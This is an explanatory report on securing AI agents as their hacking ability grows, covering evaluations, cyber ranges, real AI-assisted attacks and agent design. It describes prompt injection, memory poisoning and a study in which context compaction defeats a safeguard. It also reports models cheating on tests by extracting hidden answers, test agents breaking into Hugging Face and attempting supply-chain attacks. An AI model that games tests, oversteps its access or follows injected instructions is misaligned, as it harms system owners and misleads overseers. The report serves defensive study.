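# Can more capable AI agents be built safely as their ability to attack computer systems grows?

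## What is an AI agent, and what is offensive capability?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. A chatbot built on the same model only returns text, while an agent can search a mailbox, edit a file or run a program, then use the result to choose its next action. Companies now sell agents for programming, web browsing and office work.

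The skills behind such work, above all reading and writing code, also help an agent find and exploit security flaws in software. Developers contain agents with software, such as isolated environments and access rules, so an agent with these skills may find flaws in the software that contains it.

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), in which the US standards institute asked industry for advice, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools for "discretionary actions". This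 discretion separates an agent from an ordinary script. A script that copies appointments from emails into a calendar also changes the outside world, but its programmer fixed every step. An agent's model picks the steps while the task is running, so nobody can list them all in advance.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Maria's email about Thursday's meeting and move the meeting to the time Maria proposes. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an office task runs the same way:

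1. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles the context. This is the text that the model will receive: standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some facts about the setting (today's date, for instance) and the user's request.
2. The model processes the context and generates a reply. The reply is either a message for the user or a tool call, meaning a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Here the model generates a call to search the mailbox for messages from Maria.
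3. The harness runs the call. The model itself has no connection to the mailbox.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the context and sends the longer text back to the model. The context now includes Maria's email, which proposes three o'clock, and the model generates a call to change the calendar entry. The harness runs that too and adds the confirmation.
5. With the work done, the model generates a message to the user instead of another tool call. The loop ends.

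The closing message is often the least important thing an agent produces. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is usually the code it has changed on the user's machine. In this example, the main output is the calendar entry.

Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and on long tasks the accumulated record can exceed that limit. When a Codex session passes a set length, the harness replaces the record with a shorter version and continues from there.

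The context also mixes text from people with very different authority. Codex gives each item a role that indicates its weight, with system and developer instructions ranked above the user's. But Maria's email is in the same context as the user's request, and the model may follow a command in the email, which is the weakness that prompt injection exploits.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the loop as a control system that can observe only part of its surroundings. At step t the world is in some state Sₜ, which here includes everything in the mailbox and the calendar. The agent receives only an observation of it:

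Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ)

It updates its memory from the old memory, the new observation, its previous reasoning Z and the feedback E from its last action:

Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

The model then produces a plan, and from the plan an action:

Zₜ ~ P(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ)

Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ)

The action moves the world to a new state Sₜ₊₁ and yields new feedback, and the cycle repeats. Because Oₜ is only part of Sₜ, the agent may move the meeting without having retrieved a later email that cancels it. The sign "~" means that the plan and the action are random draws from a probability distribution, so the same email can lead to different actions on different runs, and one successful test is weak evidence about the next run. Mistakes are also more serious than in a chatbot because, as Arunkumar and colleagues note, a model's false statement becomes a concrete failure once the model can act on it. For example,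 if an agent enters the wrong date in a calendar, the user can miss a meeting.

### Layers and responsible parties

The Frontier Model Forum divides an agent into layers, because each one fails differently and needs its own protection.

| Layer | What it is | In the calendar task |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that generates plans and tool calls | Picks "search mail", then "change entry" |
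| System controls | Limits and checks around the model | A rule that allows changes to one calendar only |
| Harness | The software that supplies the context, runs tool calls and keeps memory | Runs the search and adds the result to the context |
| Tools | Anything the agent can call to read or change the outside world | Mail search, calendar editor |

System controls are either deterministic or probabilistic. Ordinary code enforces a deterministic control regardless of what the model generates, so if a rule lets an agent edit only one calendar, any call to edit another fails. A probabilistic control works only some of the time. For example, a classifier, which is a model that labels inputs, outputs or actions as allowed or suspect, might catch most malicious emails but miss a few. The brief argues that the model and the harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, whereas conventional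 deterministic controls suit the tools and the environment in which the agent runs. Those controls also limit how much damage an attack can do. A malicious email may do far more damage through an agent that can reach a whole file system and its stored passwords than through one with narrow permissions.

Several parties share the responsibility. The developer trains the model and can make it more resistant to manipulation, but has to guess at many of its uses. The deployer, such as a company that offers the calendar assistant to its staff, decides where the agent runs, what it is allowed to access and what gets logged. Tool and harness providers supply parts that others build into their agents, and a weakness in a tool affects every agent that uses it. The user grants the agent permissions, and the more it has, the more damage a failure could do. The Forum also counts the websites and merchants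 that agents deal with among the responsible parties, since they may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.

One firm often fills several of these roles, and the boundaries between them are easy to miss. OpenAI trains the models behind Codex and writes the harness, but users can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting them. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from outside have to enforce their own limits, but a user who knows only that Codex has a sandbox could easily assume it covers them too.

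### Offensive capability and the basic security terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone do something the system's owner did not intend, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Offensive capability is the ability to find vulnerabilities and use them to gain unauthorized access.

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* refers only to a "previously unknown" vulnerability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected organisations a powerful model to secure their software, specifies that the software's developers did not know of the flaw. This narrower wording is more useful because an attacker may have known about the flaw for years. No patch exists for a zero-day, so an organisation that installs every update promptly is still exposed.

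A credential is a password, key or token that grants access to a system. Most of the definitions in NIST's *credential* entry describe an object that ties an identity to something its holder controls. Agents complicate this because, if the harness uses Maria's colleague's token to open a mailbox, the mail server may be unable to distinguish the agent from the colleague. The Frontier Model Forum notes that existing identity systems are built on the assumption of a single authenticated party and predictable software.

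A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Under the definitions in NIST's *Sandbox* entry, the program can use only authorised resources and usually has restricted access to files and the network. A sandbox is itself software, so its strength depends partly on whether the program inside can find a flaw in it.

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry applies the principle to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which fits AI agents well. The calendar agent needs to read mail and edit one calendar, but not to send or delete messages. The principle is harder to follow when the access a task needs changes from step to step, and people who want their calendars updated every day will not want to approve access every morning.

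How much offensive capability should count as dangerous is a matter of judgement. A separate Frontier Model Forum report on cyber risk compares the thresholds its members have published and finds two recurring concerns: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that carries out an entire attack without human intervention. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. Microsoft's scale runs from gathering public information about threats to helping a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, while Meta's thresholds describe outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. Words like "significant" and "meaningful" have no agreed measure, as the report acknowledges, so two developers could test the same model and classify it differently.

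### Why finding a flaw to fix it resembles finding it to use it

To find a vulnerability, defenders and attackers both have to understand a program well enough to see where its behaviour departs from what its developers intended. Defenders often build a working exploit too, to prove that the flaw is real and later to check that the repair holds. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes defensive and offensive work as often relying on the same knowledge and techniques. Anthropic's security researchers say that the improvements that made one of the company's models better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. They attribute both to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say they did not specifically train the model for exploitation.

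Attack and defense require some different skills. A defender has to write a repair that leaves the rest of the program working and then get people to install it, while an attacker may need to move through a network unnoticed and carry data out. But professional testers also carry out much of that attack sequence with the owner's consent, and the code doesn't show whether the owner consented. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee by the Frontier Model Forum's director, says that an agent that finds zero-days in critical software benefits society when a responsible defender controls it and threatens society when a malicious actor does. A developer who tried to remove an agent's offensive skills would probably remove some of its defensive skills too.

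### Three dangers

Offensive capability matters in three situations that call for different remedies.

In misuse, a person deliberately directs an agent to attack someone else, usually a stranger, and the agent complies. In hijacking, the user is honest, but an outsider takes control of the agent, for example through prompt injection. The third danger, overreach, needs no attacker. An agent pursuing an ordinary task goes beyond the access or instructions it received, perhaps because a forbidden route leads to a higher score, a pattern researchers call reward hacking.

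Official documents draw similar distinctions. NIST separates attacks on models through hostile data from the risk that an uncompromised model may itself threaten a system's security, and it explicitly excludes the use of agents for cyberattacks from its request. It also lists models with backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone planted deliberately. These are most like hijacking, though the tampering happens before the user starts the agent. The Frontier Model Forum also separates misuse from the security of agents in benign use. But it uses "misaligned agent actions" for both the results of prompt injection and accumulated errors, which blurs the distinction between an agent under someone else's control and one that has gone wrong on its own.

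Misuse, hijacking and overreach are worth distinguishing because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. Checking customers' identities can keep some criminals away from a powerful model, but it does not stop a verified customer's agent from exceeding its instructions. Least privilege limits the harm from hijacking and overreach, but not from misuse, because an attacker who runs the agent chooses its privileges. Greater offensive capability worsens all three. Misusers can carry out more effective attacks, hijackers can gain control of a skilled agent already inside the victim's network, and an overreaching agent may be able to bypass access controls that block it.

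### What "safely" could mean

In the strictest sense, a safe agent does no harm at all. Nobody guarantees this for any agent with real access. OpenAI writes that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse in cybersecurity without severely impairing defensive uses. The same trade-off applies to harmless tasks. Removing the calendar agent's permission to move meetings would stop it from moving the wrong one, but would also make it useless.

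Engineers in other fields usually mean something weaker by safety, that harm stays within a known limit. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in its vocabulary for energy storage systems, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and adds that people should decide case by case what is intolerable. Billarand (2022), presenting a guide from the international standards bodies, describes tolerable risk as the level that a society accepts in a given context, and as a balance between the ideal of absolute safety and what is achievable. For an agent, someone must therefore set the limit and someone must be able to show that the agent stays under it, which is difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report says that thresholds stated directly as risk are hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain, and most developers measure capabilities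 instead. A deployer can also cap the possible damage without estimating its probability, by restricting what the agent can reach, but the cap holds only as long as the agent cannot break through the restrictions.

The third meaning is that an agent's risk should be no greater than that of a human doing the same work. British law takes this approach to self-driving vehicles. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), calls for principles under which such vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than that of the average driver. The principles must also aim to improve road safety in Great Britain overall. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, the government was still consulting on the principles two years after the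 Act.

This standard is harder to apply to agents. Road accident records allow a comparison with human drivers, but few employers count how often a human assistant leaks an email. Copies of one model also share their weaknesses, so a trick that works on one agent may work on thousands at once. And an agent that matches a human on each task can still cause more harm in total if it performs far more tasks. A task-by-task comparison would miss that problem, but the Act's second requirement would catch it because it concerns the total effect on the roads. The human standard is poorly suited to misuse, where the harm comes from an agent doing its user's work well. Amazon's threshold in the Forum's report is instead based on how much a model helps an attacker beyond what other publicly available research and tools provide.

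## How good are agents at long tasks and at breaking into computers?

AI agents do best on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as breaking into a network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. But Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its office, none met the standard it expects of employees.

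### How researchers measure task length

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's general ability by the length of task it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which uses over a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads the time horizon off the curve.

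For the best public models of early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of its figures. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which amounts to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours, the curve has to pass through 80% at 1.5 hours, an eighth of h, so (1/8)ᵏ = 1/4 and k is 2/3. The curve then predicts success on about 72% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 96-hour tasks. Success would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 44 seconds or less.

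METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones. The last figure is therefore only implied by the curve, but it may explain why an agent with a 12-hour horizon can still be an unreliable assistant. The 12-hour estimate is also uncertain, with a range of 5 to 61 hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee would be. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed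 on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How researchers measure offensive capability

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden item, the flag. Scoring is simple because the agent either returns the flag or does not. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) grades cyber tasks by how much experience a human would need to do them, from less than a year for apprentice tasks to typically more than ten years for expert tasks. Each exercise tests skills in isolation, but a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence.

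Exploit benchmarks test whether an agent can produce a working exploit. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one of them, ExploitBench. That benchmark can therefore no longer measure improvement. Another, ExploitGym, was involved in the incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

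The security company Irregular runs a harder test, FrontierCyber, in which models attack real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, so these labels seem to be a poor guide to what is difficult for models. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, Elite, which shows that a model can get a perfect score on a public benchmark and still be some way from being able to break into any system it attacks.

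A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can observe a whole attack. AISI's range The Last Ones represents a small company network. Taking it over involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. An agent that gets stuck receives credit for the steps it completed, so testers can measure progress before any model finishes the range.

### The trend

In early 2024 the best models succeeded on just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By late 2025 they succeeded on 50%, and that year AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. AISI estimated at the time that this length was doubling every eight months.

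AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, shortened that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with about 2.8 times if it doubles every eight months.

To keep results comparable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Under that limit, it estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did far better than even the faster trend predicted.

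AISI could not say whether these two marked a new trend or a single jump, partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. METR has the same problem and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

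General software skill has grown at a similar pace. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024. Outside reanalyses support the pace more than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that they never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

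The same growth in horizon can also reflect very different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore move from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with fairly little improvement. Going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, took much more. On this account, the recent gains are more impressive than they look on METR's chart.

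When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which it cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had already found cheating in other models. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Counting such runs as failures lowers the estimate of a model's ability to do the assigned work, but the runs are also evidence of offensive capability.

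### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's ability to attack computer systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

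The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing systems and never reached the industrial ones. Within weeks, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which finished both ranges. Developers can evidently raise a model's offensive capability between named releases.

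Neither of the ranges in which AISI tested Mythos Preview had active defenders, so the results leave open how the model would perform against an organisation that actively defends itself. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already gained access. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) write in *When AI Agents Attack* that the model struggled against a hardened and actively defended environment in AISI's tests, but AISI's account does not support this.

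### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional firm that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news summary of the two agencies' findings, says the range took five months to build and that models solved it the first time AISI used it.

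AISI's published results on its ranges in 2026 show how fast the models caught up:

| Range | Model | Runs that finished the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
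| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a twelfth run ended early for technical reasons) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI saw both successful models form hypotheses about the network, test them and build their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before. A configuration error made the task somewhat easier than AISI had planned by giving the models more access inside the network at the start, though no login credentials. The task's exact difficulty is therefore somewhat uncertain, but the error does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range while both newer models always succeeded.

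OpenAI's own assessment was consistent with this. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for cybersecurity capability under its risk framework. After testing GPT-6 Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out capabilities at the next level, "Critical", SiliconANGLE reports. Gooding writes that the model had found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems without human help.

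### Real work

The same generation of models looked much less impressive on office work at Epoch AI. Hong tested six models on real tasks from the group's staff and graded the output by hand against the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at a first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. The study covers one small research group, so the percentages may not apply to other offices.

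METR found a similar split when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models kept improving on tasks where a computer could check the answer. That month METR (2026) described Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks. But when models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

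Training is a likely reason. Developers have improved their models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where software can recognise success. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes months to show. Hacking resembles coding because an exploit either works or fails. An agent's poor judgement in office work is therefore weak evidence that it would be bad at hacking. Poor judgement may limit attacks that require, for example, deciding which of a company's documents are worth stealing, but neither study tested that.

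### What the test scores leave out

Zero Energy's largest omission is live defenders who would watch the network and respond to an intrusion. AISI says its results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. The ranges it used in April also did not penalise agents for actions that would have set off security alerts. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. KBY Technologies reports that, according to the NCSC, the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. But the agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that do not meet its security standards. It expects that defenders could detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they react in time.

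AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, since an attacker might find a way around the safeguards. But an ordinary customer who asked the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out the same attack could well get a different result. The safeguards matter less for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify their trained parameters.

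Success rates don't measure cost, which determines how many people can afford to attack and how often. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into Zero Energy was $168, and GPT-6 Astra's was $429. Open-weight models can be cheaper still. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's estimates that a single attempt at a range, with a budget of 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. These estimates are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and a weaker model will fail more often, but an attacker who does not mind being noticed can afford many failures.

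On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached about the level of Opus 4.5, and open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months in 2025 and later found narrower ones, but warned that these results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that came with Mythos Preview. The NCSC, however, expects open models to reach capability comparable to that of the Zero Energy winners during 2027.

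Some of the omissions make models look weaker than they are. AISI found that performance on its ranges was still rising at the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. It describes the Zero Energy findings as a lower bound.

### Attacks that people have carried out with agents

Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that China-linked groups had used its model Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe this as the first publicly reported large-scale operation with AI assistance. The disclosure came five months before Mythos Preview, at a time when the best models AISI had tested succeeded on about half of its apprentice-level tasks. The attackers evidently did not need a model that could finish a cyber range without help, perhaps because people could step in where the model got stuck.

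A year later such attacks were no longer exceptional. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses that security professionals built for authorised testing, and ran them on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one framework, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

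The agents in these incidents probed organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession, looking for weaknesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside the network from which people or agents could continue the attack.

None of the weaknesses were new, and the NCSC says the agents' tools gave attackers no new capabilities. But the agents made attacks faster and cheaper. An agent can search exhaustively, so it can find in minutes a forgotten password key that might have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC believes established security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it has seen.

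These incidents show what less capable models can do against neglected systems, so they are poor evidence that criminals already have the skills AISI measured on Zero Energy. The NCSC finds current frameworks noisy and easy to detect but warns that future ones may not be, so quieter attacks could be missing from its count.

On 3 December 2026, Eddy (2026) wrote in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had reported similar intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. According to Martin, David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

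## How does a better model change the way an agent is built?

As models improve, developers let them make decisions that ordinary code used to make, and give them more tools and accounts. For example, a shop can automate customer refunds with ordinary code or let a model decide them.

### Two ways to build a refund agent

In a fixed workflow, code picks each step and calls the model only where a step needs language. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model extracts the order number and the reason from the message. Code then looks up the order and checks that it belongs to this customer, is recent enough, and has not already been refunded. If the price is above £100, the code passes the case to an employee. Otherwise, it refunds the price to the original card and the model writes a reply.

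In a loop, the model gets the customer's message, the shop's refund policy and a set of tools, such as an order search, the courier's tracking records and a refund function. It decides what to look up, whether to give a refund and how much. Companies already sell agents for this kind of work. OpenAI (2026) describes its Presence product as a way to deploy agents that resolve customers' issues, use company systems, take approved actions and escalate.

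The workflow is easier to test because it has only a few routes, but it can't handle a case its programmer did not foresee. If the customer bought two kettles, paid partly with a gift card and wants one replaced and the other refunded, the workflow has to hand the case to an employee. A capable model in a loop may be able to resolve the case. Using the model also saves the shop from writing a new branch for every odd request.

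In exchange, the shop loses checks that the workflow performed every time:

| Check | Fixed workflow | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to this customer | Code compares the accounts | The model may take the customer's word for it |
| The amount is right | Code copies the price from the order | The model chooses a number |
| The money goes to the original card | Code has no other option | Depends on what the refund tool accepts |
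| Nobody has refunded the order before | Code checks the record | The model has to think of looking |
| An employee sees large refunds | Code compares the price with £100 | The model applies a written rule and may make an exception |

The shop can restore most of these by building them into the refund tool, which could reject any amount above the price paid. But someone has to notice that they are missing, and the agent will still issue refunds without them.

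Many developers mix the two designs. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a major shift towards "controllable orchestration", in which the developer specifies the stages of a task and the permitted moves between them, and the model decides what to do within each stage. For example, a shop could let the model choose how to investigate a complaint but use code to handle the payment.

### What better models have encouraged

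Small gains in reliability make much longer runs practical. If every step succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the task, an agent finishes a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it finishes 95% of the time. Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, so this is a rough guide. Meta's Muse, a personal agent launched in September 2026, keeps working after the user closes the app, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). OpenAI launched a similar product, Dots, the same month. The user has to trust such an agent while nobody is watching it, and an early mistake can affect hours of later work.

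Developers have also replaced narrow tools with general ones. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a shift from agents that make fixed calls to particular services towards agents that write and run their own code, or that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. A refund function can only issue refunds, but a browser logged in to the shop's administration page can do anything that page allows, including changing prices or customers' addresses. A shell, which runs typed commands, may reach every file and stored password on the machine. The Frontier Model Forum judges a tool's risk by what data it can access, what it can change and whether it can communicate externally, and general tools tend to score badly on all three.

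Memory that lasts between sessions saves the user from repeating things. Muse can recall a friend's dietary restrictions when it plans a dinner party, even if the user mentioned them only once. But the agent then relies on notes that it may no longer be able to check against their source. A false entry can influence its work indefinitely, and an outsider can plant one in an attack known as memory poisoning.

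For large jobs, a main agent can delegate parts to sub-agents, which each have their own context and can work in parallel. Each trusts the other, because the sub-agent acts on the main agent's instructions and the main agent acts on the sub-agent's report. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a sub-agent can read an untrusted web page and return only a few structured facts, which keeps the page's text away from the main agent. It also warns that if the main agent trusts the report more than it would trust the page, it will also give more trust to a malicious instruction that gets from the page into the report.

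Standard connectors make it easy to add more services. With the Model Context Protocol, a company can build one connector to its service that many agents can use. The protocol gives deployers a single place to keep a list of permitted tools and a log of their use, and some versions let a user grant access for one task only. The Forum cautions that these protections depend on how carefully each developer implements them. Anthropic adds that a company can inspect a connector installed on its own machine and keep using the version it inspected, but the operator of a remote connector can change what it does after the company has approved it.

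Personal agents have the most standing access to their users' accounts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI's Dots can browse, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan in December 2026. Each one has its own cloud computer and a choice of more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026). Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, notes that they can also sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager.

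Both companies let users narrow this access. Muse's users can let it read email but not send it, and the software enters passwords without showing them to the model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that a permission can cover a single transaction or a limited period. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's settings control when it reads or acts in a connected account, but do not change the permissions the service itself has granted. If those settings failed, the connection could therefore allow more than the user had chosen.

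Standing access also makes least privilege harder to define. When an agent looks for ways to help before anyone asks, there is no specific request from which to determine what access it needs at that moment.

### Context compaction

When a long run fills the context window, the harness has a model summarise the earlier history, and the agent continues from the summary. This process, called context compaction, loses detail and can also lose the record of who wrote what.

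*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) tested what this does to a safeguard called Progent. Before the agent uses any tool, Progent has a model read the user's request and write a policy, a list of the actions the request justifies. Ordinary code then blocks all other actions. If the user asks how much they spent in March, the policy permits no transfers, so a malicious instruction hidden in a bank record cannot move money.

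Progent treats the latest user message as the user's own words. But in all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded in Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. Anything the summary repeats from an email or an attacker's document then appears to come from the user.

Progent's own integrations write one policy per session, whereas the researchers had it write a new one for every request. A later summary can't compromise a policy written once per session, but that policy leaves the agent nearly useless for follow-up work. In the researchers' tests, agents completed a second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a single policy and in 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request.

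Most of the experiments used two older OpenAI models, gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, and AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks with planted attacks. After compaction, attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with the Progent safeguard and 33 of 100 without it, so the safeguard had almost stopped working. The position of the summary mattered, since 16 of 30 policies named the attacker's account as one the agent could use when the summary arrived as a user message, but none of 28 did when the same text arrived as the result of a tool call.

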